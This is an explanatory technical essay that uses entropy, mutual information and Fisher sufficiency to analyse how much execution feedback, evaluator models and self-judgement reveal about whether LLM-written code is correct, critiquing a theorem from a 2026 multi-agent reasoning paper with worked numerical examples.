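# When Execution Feedback Fully Reveals Whether a Solution Is Correct

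## Solutions, verifiers and bits: the background

Language models make mistakes when they write programs, so users need a way to check whether a program is correct. Three common ways are to run the program, ask another model to assess it, or ask the model that wrote it. These methods differ in how much they reveal, and information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty, can quantify the difference.

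In a small Python exercise, a function receives two tuples (fixed sequences of values) and should pair each element of the first with an element of the second, returning to the start of the second when it runs out. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (7, 8) should produce the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 7). A model writes a plausible-looking function that builds each pair by passing two values to `tuple()`. Python's `tuple()` accepts at most one value, so the function raises an error on the first pair.

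Running the code takes a fraction of a second and shows that the line is wrong, because Python stops with a type error and a message that `tuple()` got two arguments. An evaluator model that reads the same code without running it may miss the mistake. The model that wrote the line can also check it, but whatever led it to write `tuple()` with two values may also lead it to rate the line as correct.

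A *solution*, τ, is the program, answer or tool call that a model produces for a task x. Its *quality*, Q, is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. A function that passes nine out of ten tests therefore has quality 0 if correctness requires passing all ten. A *verifier* is any procedure that takes a solution and returns feedback on its quality.

A solution can be judged correct by two standards. *Test-defined quality*, Q_T, is 1 if the solution passes the given tests. *Intended quality*, Q*, is 1 if the solution does what the person who set the task wanted. The two can differ even in the tuple exercise. A version that passes every test still crashes when the second tuple is empty, because it divides by that tuple's length, and none of the tests include an empty tuple. Plain Q stands for either standard where the choice makes no difference, and the arithmetic of bits is the same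 for both.

The three kinds of feedback also have symbols. *Execution feedback*, e, is the report from running a solution. It consists of a flag for whether the run finished without errors, a pass or fail mark for each test, and any error messages. *Model-based evaluation*, σ_v, is a structured verdict from a language model prompted to act as a dedicated evaluator, without being given the true answer. It typically contains a yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of suspected errors. *Self-judgement*, σ, is a model's unaided written opinion on whether a solution is correct, which can be sorted into "correct", "incorrect" and perhaps "uncertain".

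The question of how these compare comes from research on multi-agent reasoning, where several instances of a model propose solutions, review them and merge the results. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues released a paper on such systems, first titled PRISM and later DIANOIA. They wanted to explain why a multi-agent design helps a great deal on one task and barely at all on another. They divide the gain among three sources: the chance that at least one proposal is correct, the fidelity of the feedback, and how well the system turns proposals and feedback into a final answer. On fidelity, they state a theorem that under certain conditions execution feedback is a "sufficient statistic" for quality, meaning it keeps everything the data reveal about quality. They also rank types of feedback, with execution at the top and self-judgement at the bottom. The tuple exercise comes from one of the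 paper's runs.

### Measuring uncertainty

Before any feedback arrives, a user usually knows at most how often the model's solutions to similar problems are correct. This share of correct solutions is the *pass rate*, p. The user is most uncertain about a new solution when p = 0.5 and has little uncertainty left when p = 0.99. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty.

Claude Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He started from three properties that a reasonable measure should have. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. When one choice is split into two successive choices, the original uncertainty should equal the weighted sum of the uncertainties at each step. Shannon proved that only one formula has all three properties, up to a constant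 that sets the unit. He put little weight on the proof and thought the definition's real justification lay in its consequences.

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For a solution that is either correct or incorrect, the formula is

H(Q) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The surprise of an outcome is the logarithm of one divided by its probability, and entropy is the average surprise. An outcome with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has a surprise of zero bits.

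Now suppose that the user sees some signal S, which could be a test report or an evaluator's verdict. *Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains:

H(Q | S) = Σₛ P(S = s) · H(Q | S = s)

To compute it, take each value that the signal can have, work out how uncertain quality still is after that value, and average the results, weighting each by how often the value occurs. *Mutual information* is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

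I(Q; S) = H(Q) − H(Q | S)

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which the signal reduces uncertainty about quality. *Mathematical Theory of Communication* shows that knowing one quantity never increases the average uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only when the two are independent. Mutual information therefore ranges from 0, when the signal is independent of quality, to H(Q), when the signal leaves no uncertainty about quality.

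### The one-bit limit

The entropy of a quantity with two possible values is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. So feedback on a single solution, however long, can supply at most one bit about whether that solution is correct. An execution report may contain twenty test results and a page of error messages, but nearly all of that is information about something else, such as where the fault lies. Although a programmer may need that information to repair the code, it doesn't count towards I(Q; e).

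The limit is often well below one bit. At a pass rate of 0.9, H(Q) is 0.469 bits, and at 0.99 it is 0.081 bits. The curve is nearly flat in the middle (p = 0.4 still gives 0.971) and drops steeply towards the ends. It is also symmetrical, so uncertainty is as low at a pass rate of 0.01 as at 0.99.

A verifier is fully informative when I(Q; S) = H(Q), meaning that it removes all the uncertainty about whether a solution is correct. Such a verifier still provides little information if there was little uncertainty to begin with. The DIANOIA paper's results on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises with tests, show how the amount can vary between models. In a single run each on the 500 problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 76.0% and the stronger Gemini-3.5-Flash solved 93.0%. At those pass rates, a perfect verdict provides 0.795 bits per solution for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.366 bits for Gemini-3.5-Flash.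 The tests are the same for both models, but there is less uncertainty about whether the stronger model's solutions are correct.

A verifier can still be useful when it supplies little information on average, because entropy doesn't measure the harm a mistake would do. At p = 0.99, a perfect verifier supplies about 0.014 bits when it reports "correct", which the user already expected, and 6.6 bits when it reports "incorrect". The average is low because "incorrect" reports are rare, but one of them may keep a broken program out of a bank's payment system.

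A pass rate of 76% on a benchmark could mean that the model has a 76% chance of solving each task, in which case a perfect verdict provides 0.795 bits of information. It could also mean that the model always solves 76% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The verdict then adds nothing for anyone who knows the model's record on the task at hand. Real models fall somewhere between, with some tasks they nearly always solve and some they nearly never do. Applying the formula to a pooled pass rate therefore gives the uncertainty of a user who knows only the overall rate, which is an upper limit on the average uncertainty of someone who knows the model's chances on each task.

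### A verifier that makes mistakes

Evaluator models and self-judgement get some verdicts wrong. A verifier's *false acceptance rate*, α = P(accept | Q = 0), is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Its *false rejection rate*, β = P(reject | Q = 1), is the share of correct solutions that it rejects.

In this example, p = 0.4, α = 0.1 and β = 0.15. The error rates are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any model.

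For example, among 1,000 solutions with a pass rate of 0.4, 400 are correct and 600 are wrong. The verifier rejects 15% of the correct ones, so it accepts 340 and rejects 60. It accepts 10% of the wrong ones, which is 60, and rejects the other 540. In total, it accepts 400 solutions and rejects 600.

Before the verdict, the uncertainty is H(Q) = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.971 bits.

After an acceptance, the chance that the solution is correct is 340/400, or 0.85. The entropy at 0.85 is 0.610 bits. After a rejection, the chance that the solution is correct is 60/600, or 0.10, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. Acceptances make up 40% of the verdicts and rejections 60%, so the uncertainty that remains on average is

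H(Q | σ) = 0.4 × 0.610 + 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.525 bits

and the mutual information is 0.971 − 0.525 = 0.446 bits. That is about 46% of what there was to learn.

This verifier supplies less than half of the available information, even though it gives the right verdict on 880 solutions out of 1,000. Accuracy is a poor guide to information. A verifier that rejects everything would be right 60% of the time at this pass rate, but it would supply zero bits. Error rates this small still matter, since either kind of error alone is enough to lose more than a quarter of the available information. If the verifier never accepted a wrong solution but still rejected 15% of the correct ones, the mutual information would rise to 0.681 bits. If it never rejected a correct solution but still accepted 10% of the wrong ones, the mutual information would be 0.714 bits.

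More generally, a verdict carries no information whenever α + β = 1, because the verifier then accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often. The information rises again when α + β exceeds 1. A verifier that is always wrong is fully informative to anyone who knows this, because they can reverse its verdicts. Mutual information measures how closely a signal tracks quality, but a user still has to know how to interpret the signal.

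The pass rate affects the result as well. The table keeps the error rates of the example and changes only p.

| Pass rate p | H(Q), the most that any verdict can supply | I(Q; σ) with α = 0.1, β = 0.15 | Share of H(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.971 bits | 0.446 bits | 46% |
| 0.5 | 1.000 bits | 0.459 bits | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.469 bits | 0.173 bits | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.081 bits | 0.020 bits | 25% |

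So the error-prone verifier at p = 0.4 provides over five times as many bits per solution as a flawless one can at p = 0.99. Comparing two verifiers in bits is fair only if both check the same mix of correct and wrong solutions.

The row for p = 0.9 also shows that a single verdict can increase uncertainty, which is why the definition of mutual information includes the words "on average". Of 1,000 solutions at that pass rate, the verifier rejects 135 of the 900 correct ones and 90 of the 100 wrong ones. A rejected solution therefore has a 60% chance of being correct. The user was 90% sure of the solution before the verdict, so a rejection raises the uncertainty from 0.469 to 0.971 bits. Uncertainty still falls on average, because acceptances are much more common and leave only a 1.3% chance of error.

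## The sufficiency theorem and what "sufficient" means

A perfect verdict on a solution supplies H(Q) bits, and no feedback can supply more. Theorem 3.5(a) of the DIANOIA paper gives a condition under which execution feedback reaches that limit. In the February 2026 version, the condition is that quality is "deterministically computable from execution feedback e". The conclusion is that e is then a sufficient statistic for the quality of the solution, which Yang and colleagues write as

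I(Q; e) = H(Q)

The paper's examples are code with a test suite and tool calls that return a value. The proof is short and correct, but its premises need more care. So does the term "sufficient statistic", which had an exact meaning in statistics long before anyone applied it to language models.

### The proof

One premise is determinism (the paper's Assumption 4), which means that running the same solution always produces the same feedback. The feedback is then a function of the solution, e = E(τ), where E is the executor, the environment that runs the code. The tests are part of the task, so for any given task the executor needs only the solution as input.

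The other premise is that a decoder exists. A decoder is a rule g that turns a report into a 1 or a 0 and matches the quality of the solution every time:

Q(τ) = g(e)

For code, the paper's decoder returns 1 if the run finished without errors and every test passed. Otherwise it returns 0.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to one task and only four different reports occur. 400 solutions pass every test, 250 pass some tests and fail others, 200 fail every test, and 150 crash. The pass rate is 0.4, so H(Q) is 0.971 bits. The decoder returns 1 for the all-pass report and 0 for the other three. A user who has seen a solution's report knows which of the four groups it belongs to, and all the solutions in a group have the same quality. No uncertainty remains within any group, so none remains on average:

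H(Q | e) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0

The mutual information is therefore 0.971 − 0 = 0.971 bits, which is all of H(Q). The same argument works in general because the decoder fixes the probability that the solution is correct at either 0 or 1 for every report, so the conditional entropy is zero.

The last step of the proof shows that the solution adds nothing for someone who already has the report:

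P(Q = q | τ, e) = P(Q = q | e)

Both sides equal 1 when q = g(e) and 0 otherwise. This equality justifies the word "sufficient". A programmer who has the all-pass report would not become more certain about Q by studying the source code, because the report already determines Q.

### Determinism and the decoder

The proof uses determinism only in its first line, and determinism alone does not make feedback informative. A checker that returns "pass" for every solution, including an empty file, is deterministic, but its false acceptance rate is 1 and its false rejection rate is 0. Therefore α + β = 1, and I(Q; e) is zero at every pass rate.

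Developers can build such a checker by accident when they test tool calls. They often replace the real service with a mock, which returns a canned response. If the mock returns "OK" whatever the arguments are, its feedback is deterministic but is the same for correct and incorrect calls.

A checker that only parses the code is deterministic too, and a little more useful. If it rejects 100 of the 600 wrong solutions in the example and accepts everything else, it supplies 0.079 bits out of a possible 0.971.

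Determinism isn't necessary either. A test harness (the program that runs the tests and writes the report) might also log how long each test took. If two runs of the same solution take 0.31 and 0.34 seconds, the report is not a function of the solution and Assumption 4 fails. But the pass marks are the same in both logs and a decoder can ignore the timings, so the report still supplies the full 0.971 bits.

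Variation does harm only when it lets a correct solution and a wrong one produce the same report. Suppose a busy server makes 5% of the correct solutions time out, and the harness records a time-out as an ordinary failure. A failing report may now come from a correct solution, and the mutual information falls to 0.843 bits. If the harness labeled time-outs separately, and no wrong solution ever timed out, a decoder could infer from that label that the solution was correct, and the loss would disappear.

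The table collects these invented checkers, all at a pass rate of 0.4.

| Checker | Same report on every run? | Does a decoder exist? | I(Q; e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all the tests | Yes | Yes | 0.971 bits |
| Always returns "pass" | Yes | No | 0 bits |
| Only parses the code | Yes | No | 0.079 bits |
| Runs all the tests and logs timings | No | Yes | 0.971 bits |
| Runs all the tests, but 5% of correct solutions time out and count as failures | No | No | 0.843 bits |

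The full 0.971 bits appear exactly where a decoder exists, and this holds in general. H(Q | e) is a weighted average of nonnegative entropies, so it is zero only if every report that occurs leaves zero entropy. The entropy of a two-valued quantity is zero only at probabilities 0 and 1. So when H(Q | e) is zero, each report comes only from correct solutions or only from wrong ones, and a decoder g can map each report to the quality its solutions share. The theorem's condition and conclusion therefore both mean that no correct solution shares a report with a wrong one.

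If a model never fails, even the always-pass checker satisfies this condition, because every "pass" report comes from a correct solution and the equation I(Q; e) = H(Q) becomes 0 = 0. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the pass rate lies strictly between 0 and 1 (Assumption 2).

Determinism matters in the paper for the definition of code quality, not for the proof. Yang and colleagues define the quality of code from its test results, so a solution that passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday would be correct on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, with no fixed quality to learn. The definition requires only that the verdict be stable, so timings can vary freely.

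### Two wordings of the condition

The February version is inconsistent about which condition it relies on. Theorem 3.5(a) has the right one, since "deterministically computable from" the feedback means that a decoder exists. But the theorem's label restricts it to "tasks with deterministic verification", and Proposition 3.3, which compares execution feedback with self-judgement, has determinism as its only condition. The paper uses "deterministic" to mean both that the executor always gives the same report for a given solution and that the report determines the solution's quality.

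The confusion leads to a false statement in Yang and colleagues' derivation of a bound on their system's performance. They write that "under Assumption 4, execution feedback e perfectly reveals quality", but the always-pass checker satisfies Assumption 4 and reveals nothing about quality.

The later version corrects the sentence to begin "under Assumption 4 together with completeness of the verifier" and changes the heading above it from "Deterministic Execution" to "Complete and Deterministic Verification". Verification is complete when a decoder exists, meaning that the feedback contains enough information to determine quality without error. The February version already sorted tasks by type of verifier and used "complete verification" for benchmarks whose execution results determine quality. The revision changed the stated conditions to match this existing idea and left the proof unchanged.

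The difference matters most to someone applying the theorem. A developer who had only the February label might run a checker several times, see identical reports, and conclude that the condition holds, even though a checker that passes every solution would also produce identical reports.

### Is the theorem true by definition?

A sceptic can object that the theorem has no content. Definition D.5 in the later version lists what an execution report contains, then adds that for code generation, quality is "typically" 1 when the run succeeds and every test passes, and 0 otherwise. This already makes quality a function of the report, and the proof cites this definition to conclude that the report determines quality. Similarly, a doctor could define a fever as any reading above 38°C on one particular thermometer, then prove that it detects every fever, even if the thermometer were broken.

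The objection is correct for test-defined quality, Q_T. The result follows from the definition in one step, so no experiment could disprove it. Defining quality the same way with a checker that always passes would make every solution correct.

For intended quality, Q*, the theorem is not circular, but it applies only when a decoder exists for the task, and the proof does not help show that one does. The paper contains both notions of quality. Its first definition sets Q to 1 exactly when τ is "a correct solution for input x", with no mention of tests. The later definition, based on test results, agrees with the first only if passing the tests is equivalent to being a correct solution. Whether the two are equivalent is an empirical question that depends on the test suite.

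In the tuple exercise, two programs get the all-pass report. One divides by the second tuple's length, so it crashes when that tuple is empty. The other uses Python's `cycle`, which repeats a sequence indefinitely, and returns an empty list in that case. If the user wants the function to handle empty tuples, only the second program is correct. Because both programs get the same report, no decoder for Q* exists.

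The loss can be small. Suppose that 40 of the 400 all-pass solutions in the earlier example have a fault of this kind, and that all the failing solutions are wrong. The pass rate by the user's standard is then 0.36, so H(Q*) is 0.943 bits. An all-pass report leaves a 10% chance that the solution is wrong, which is 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and 40% of solutions get that report. On average, 0.188 bits remain, so the report supplies 0.755 bits, or about 80% of the original uncertainty. That is good feedback by most standards, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

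Yang and colleagues make modest claims for the mathematics. They call their formalism lightweight and say the analysis is best read as "a lower-bound design lens". On this reading, the theorem is useful because it gives designers something to check, namely whether any two solutions get the same report but differ in quality. One such pair proves that the feedback is incomplete, while a long search that finds none is evidence of completeness but not proof. With a pass/fail suite, the obvious place to search is among solutions that passed every test, by grading a sample of them by hand or running them on new inputs. Real test suites often fail this check.

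This seems a fair defence of the condition, but it is less convincing as a defence of how the paper sometimes describes the conclusion. The February version credits execution feedback with "providing verifiable ground truth rather than subjective assessment", and most readers will take "ground truth" to mean that the program does what its user wanted. Without further evidence, the theorem supports only the weaker claim that the program passed its tests.

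### Sufficient statistics in Fisher's sense

The idea of a sufficient statistic comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) included sufficiency among the criteria for a good estimate. According to *How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician*, the same paper introduced the terms "consistency", "efficiency" and "likelihood", as well as the modern statistical sense of "parameter". *The Revolutionary Paper, 1922* (2007) recounts that Fisher introduced sufficiency through an example before he published the general theory, and some histories therefore date the concept to 1920.

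A parameter θ is an unknown quantity that sets the probabilities of the data X. A statistic T(X) is anything one can compute from X. Under the modern definition, T(X) is sufficient for θ if the distribution of X given T(X) does not depend on θ.

Suppose a model has an unknown probability θ of solving a task and makes three independent attempts. The data are the three results in order, such as correct, correct, wrong. The number of correct attempts is a sufficient statistic for θ. If two attempts were correct, the wrong one came first, second or third. Each of these sequences has probability θ²(1 − θ), so given the total, each has a one in three chance, whether θ is 0.5 or 0.9. Someone who knows the total therefore learns nothing more about θ from the order.

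By contrast, the summary "at least one attempt was correct" is not sufficient. Given that summary, the chance that all three attempts were correct still depends on θ. It is 0.143 if θ is 0.5 and 0.730 if θ is 0.9. The full results therefore contain information about θ that the summary omits.

Statisticians usually check sufficiency with the factorisation criterion. T is sufficient if the probability of the data splits into two factors,

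P(x; θ) = a(T(x), θ) · h(x)

where h does not involve θ, and a depends on the data only through T. For the three attempts, the probability of any sequence with k correct results is θᵏ(1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ. The only feature of the data in this expression is k, so h can simply be 1.

There is also a Bayesian form, which treats θ as a random quantity. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the user believes before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior once the data arrive. T is sufficient if the posterior is the same whether the user updates on all the data or only on T:

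P(θ | X) = P(θ | T(X))

In terms of mutual information, this means that I(θ; T(X)) = I(θ; X) for every prior. The equation must hold for every prior because it can hold for a single prior even when the statistic is useless. For example, someone already certain of θ can learn nothing from the data or any summary of them, so both sides are zero.

The last step in the proof of Theorem 3.5(a) is this Bayesian condition, with Q in place of θ, the solution τ in place of the data, and the report e in place of T. The substitution is legitimate, but it reverses the usual relationship between parameter and data. In Fisher's problem, the parameter generates the data. For example, the results of a model's attempts depend on its chance of success. Three attempts leave a great deal of doubt about that chance, and even a thousand would leave some. In the theorem, the data are the program the model writes,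 and the program and the task together determine its quality Q, meaning whether it is correct.

It is still possible to put the theorem in Fisher's terms. Treat the correct solutions as draws from one distribution and the wrong solutions as draws from another, so that Q is a parameter with two possible values. Bayes' rule then gives

P(τ | Q = q) = P(τ) · [1 if g(e) = q, otherwise 0] / P(Q = q)

The factor P(τ) doesn't involve q, and the rest depends on the solution only through its report, so the factorisation criterion holds, though somewhat trivially. Under Fisher's definition, we compare the data's distribution under different parameter values, with the statistic held fixed. If the report is "all tests passed", Q can only be 1, so there is no second distribution to compare. The report is sufficient because it leaves nothing to estimate, which almost never happens in the problems for which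 statisticians developed the concept.

### When a sufficient report leaves doubt

The statement of the theorem uses "e is a sufficient statistic" and "I(Q; e) = H(Q)" as if they meant the same thing. In general they don't. A report computed from the solution is sufficient when it keeps everything that the solution reveals about quality:

I(Q; e) = I(Q; τ)

Feedback is fully informative when it removes all uncertainty about quality, so I(Q; e) = H(Q). If the solution determines quality, then I(Q; τ) also equals H(Q), and feedback is sufficient exactly when it is fully informative. The theorem assumes a decoder and a deterministic executor, which together make quality a function of the solution, so it can treat the two conditions as the same without error.

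They differ when quality depends on something that is absent from both the solution and the task description. Suppose many users ask for a program that sorts a list of customers by name. Of these users, 80% want the list sorted by surname and 20% by first name, but none of them says which. The model can't tell, so it writes a surname sorter half the time and a first-name sorter the other half, and all its programs work. One test in the suite passes only if the list is in surname order, so the report shows which kind of program the model wrote.

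A surname sorter has an 80% chance of being what the user wanted, and a first-name sorter has a 20% chance. Overall, half the solutions satisfy their users, so H(Q*) is 1 bit. After either report, the remaining uncertainty is 0.722 bits, the entropy of an 80/20 split. The report therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.278 bits.

Reading the program adds nothing new, because the code shows which order it uses and the report has already shown that. The report is a sufficient statistic for Q* in the full sense of the term, but the user still has 72% of the original uncertainty.

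If the users' preferences were evenly divided, a program of either kind would have a 50% chance of satisfying its user, so the solution would carry no information about quality. Every report computed from the solution would then be sufficient, including the always-pass checker's, because a statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the information the solution carries about quality, even when there is none.

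The missing 0.722 bits are easy to get by asking the user. But the user's answer doesn't come from the solution, so a report that included it would no longer be a function of the solution.

### The data processing inequality

The general limit on what a report can gain from a solution is the data processing inequality. Suppose that some process produces Z from Y, possibly with random noise, and has no other access to X. Then

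I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is quality, Y is the solution and Z is the report. Running, summarising or analysing a solution cannot yield more information about its quality than the solution already contains.

The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly provide about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The conditional term I(X; Z | Y) is the average number of bits that Z adds for someone who already has Y. It is zero, because the process made Z from Y alone. Rearranging what is left gives

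I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z)

So processing loses exactly I(X; Y | Z) bits. This quantity is never negative, which proves the inequality, and processing loses nothing exactly when it is zero. For a report e on a solution τ, that condition is I(Q; τ | e) = 0, which means the solution adds no information about Q once the report is known. This is the same as the Bayesian condition for sufficiency.

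The DIANOIA paper includes the inequality as Lemma L.4 but gives the wrong condition for equality. The lemma states that the two sides are equal if and only if the step from Y to Z is "an invertible transformation". Invertibility is enough for equality, because Y can then be recovered from Z, but it is not necessary, and the paper's own Theorem 3.5(a) is a counterexample. The two programs for the tuple exercise, one using division and the other using `cycle`, both produce the all-pass report. The step from solution to report is therefore not invertible, because the report doesn't show which program ran. Yet by the theorem, the report preserves all the information about test-defined quality.

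If the lemma were right, a report could be sufficient only if it were detailed enough to reconstruct the program, and sufficiency would no longer serve its purpose of identifying what one can safely discard. The mistake is easy to fix, because the last line of the lemma's proof gives the correct expression for the loss, and the equality condition can be read off it. The proof of Theorem 3.5(a) doesn't use the lemma, so the theorem still holds. The lemma is worded the same way in the February version and the later one.

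### The smallest sufficient report

A sufficient statistic can contain much more than it needs. In the earlier example, the three results in order are sufficient for θ because they are all the data, but the number of correct attempts is also sufficient and more compact. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so any further compression would lose information about θ.

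Under the theorem's conditions, the minimal sufficient statistic for quality is a single bit, pass or fail. This bit is g(e), which equals Q, so it is sufficient. To see that it is minimal, let T be any other sufficient statistic computed from the solution τ. Because T is sufficient, I(Q; T) = I(Q; τ), and because the solution determines quality, I(Q; τ) = H(Q). So H(Q | T) = 0, which means a decoder can recover the pass/fail bit from T.

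The result is a special case of a more general one. For any two-valued Q, the probability that the solution is correct, given everything it contains, is a minimal sufficient statistic. In the customer list example, that probability is either 0.8 or 0.2. When the tests determine Q, it is either 1 or 0, so the verdict alone conveys it.

A report can contain much more information than whether the solution is correct. A suite of 20 tests has 1,048,576 possible patterns of passes and failures, and exactly one decodes to "correct". In the example with 1,000 solutions and four reports, the entropy of the report is 1.904 bits. Of these, 0.971 bits are about whether the solution is correct, and the other 0.933 bits distinguish the three ways the wrong solutions failed.

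## Why run a program whose text already determines the answer?

Under the conditions of Theorem 3.5(a), a programmer who has the test report learns nothing more about quality by reading the code. The reverse also holds. Yang and colleagues define quality as a function of the solution τ and the task x. Someone who has both, with the tests as part of the task, therefore has everything needed to work out Q:

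H(Q | τ, x) = 0, and so I(Q; e | τ, x) = 0

Programmers constantly run functions they have just written, and the results often surprise them, even though running the program adds zero bits of information by this measure. In the tuple exercise, the error message was useful although the model could see the faulty call it had written and Python's manual gives the rule that the call broke.

The equations are correct, but they describe a reader who has already worked out everything the text implies. Shannon's definitions depend only on probabilities, not on the work of calculating them. People and language models have limited time, so running the program can replace work they could not do reliably themselves.

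### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits. In one of its examples, an intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but is useless to someone who cannot break the cipher.

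Their measure starts from a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. Each rule f takes what the reader sees and returns a probability for every possible answer. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true answer, for example 3.32 bits if that probability was only 10%. The *predictive V-entropy* is the lowest average loss that the rules in V can achieve:

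H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who sees nothing. *V-information* is the drop in loss that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues also require that a reader can always ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, both quantities equal Shannon's. The arrow is needed because V-information can differ by direction. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard.

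Processing data can increase V-information. For example, suppose each line of a two-line program has an independent 50% chance of containing a flipped sign, and two flipped signs cancel out. The program is then correct if it has no flipped signs or two of them, so H(Q) is 1 bit and the text determines Q. For a reader who can examine only one line, the program has a 50% chance of being correct whatever that line contains. The reader's best loss is therefore 1 bit, and I_V(τ → Q) = 0. A test run produces a pass or a fail, which the same reader can interpret, so I_V(e → Q) = 1 bit. The run increases V-information even though mutual information stays at 1 bit.

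Xu and colleagues describe such cases as violations of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Data Checklist*, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Their wording is more accurate, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information. It still holds here, but it doesn't cover V-information, which is a different quantity.

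Zhang and colleagues also call a summary sufficient relative to a family of models if the full data add almost no V-information beyond it, with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. For the two-line program, the text and the report are each sufficient for Q if the reader is unlimited, but only the report is sufficient if the reader sees one line.

### A program that runs for a million steps

Time is a more realistic limit than the number of lines. For example, a *cellular automaton* can consist of a row of 64 cells, each black or white. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, each with a number.

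Suppose a task asks for a starting row that makes the first cell black after a million steps of rule 30, which produces irregular patterns. A model submits a short program with its chosen row, and half of its submissions are correct. The program's text determines the final colour, so I(Q; τ) is 1 bit. Suppose also that finding the last row requires computing every row before it.

A reader with time for only a thousand steps can only guess at even odds and gets 0 bits from the text. Another reader attempts the whole calculation but makes mistakes and is right only 75% of the time. That reader's loss is 0.811 bits, so the text supplies 0.189 usable bits. Anyone who sees the report gets the full bit, and a laptop can do the 64 million cell updates in about a second.

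The number of steps alone does not show how hard a program's output is to predict. A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 million takes 10 million steps, but a reader who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get 50,000,005,000,000 without running it. Running the program is valuable when the reader's family V contains no such shortcut. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the same idea to physics, where running a simulation turns implicit structure into a form researchers can use.

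### What epiplexity adds

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues tested how much a trained model can predict without running the steps. They gave language models random starting rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which gives periodic patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, whose patterns are complex but partly regular, they kept improving slowly. All three rules need the same number of cell updates.

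Finzi and colleagues wanted to separate the structure that an observer can learn from what still looks random to that observer. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. They choose the one with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is its average loss. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X), and its loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). Rule 30 has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 has a good deal of both.

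Both H_T and S_T have conditional versions for predicting one thing from another. If the input is a solution τ and the target is its quality Q, H_T(Q | τ) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who has read the program and has time T, so this is the quantity that matters for verdicts. The conditional epiplexity, S_T(Q | τ), measures how much the observer must know to make the prediction, and it is little help in judging whether a given solution is correct. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity mainly to compare training data.

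Epiplexity repairs a weakness in V-entropy, which limits how long a predictor takes to run but ignores how hard it is to find. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and a family V that includes every possible list of 1,000 verdicts. One of these lists has every verdict right, so H_V(Q | τ) is zero even if nobody could find that list without running the programs. In the epiplexity calculation, the list adds about 1,000 bits of program length, which cancels the reduction in entropy. A verifier that already exists doesn't need to be found, though, so V-information is the simpler tool for it.

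Another of their experiments shows where extra computation stops helping. They took random rows of 32 cells, applied four steps of rule 30, and hid the first h cells of the starting row from the model. With enough training, the model's loss fell to h bits and stayed there. The compute needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as you would expect if the model were in effect trying all 2ʰ ways to fill in the hidden cells.

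### Missing computation and missing information

The doubt that a limited reader has about a solution can be split in the same way:

H_V(Q | τ, x) = H(Q | τ, x) + [H_V(Q | τ, x) − H(Q | τ, x)]

Here x is everything the reader knows about the task. H(Q | τ, x) is the *missing information*, the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited computation. The difference in brackets is the *missing computation*. It is never negative, and it shrinks as the reader gains better prediction rules. In the experiment with hidden cells, the missing information was h bits, and training removed the missing computation above that level.

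Under Yang and colleagues' definition of quality, a reader is missing no information only if x includes everything that quality depends on. A model that has the description but not the tests may lack information that it cannot recover by reasoning.

In the customer list example from the previous section, where users don't say which sort order they want, reading the program supplies 0.278 bits out of 1. Suppose each user has a private test that passes only for the order they want. The test report shows whether the program uses that order, so it supplies the other 0.722 bits. These bits are new Shannon information. The data processing inequality still holds, because the report depends on both the program and the user's test.

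A tool call can provide new information in the same way. Yang and colleagues assume determinism for both ordinary code and calls made through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. But a request to cancel booking 417 succeeds only if that booking exists, and the text of the request doesn't show whether it does. The feedback therefore has the form e = E(τ, w), where w is the state of the outside world.

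*AGIBenchmark* (2026) builds its tasks around such a state. In a travel task, the state consists of bookings, cancellations and requests, and in a finance task it includes a ledger. A hidden variable determines whether a particular operation took effect, and the agent sees only what the tools return. If the reply to a booking request is ambiguous, the agent may be able to find out whether the booking went through by looking up the list of bookings, but not by rereading the request.

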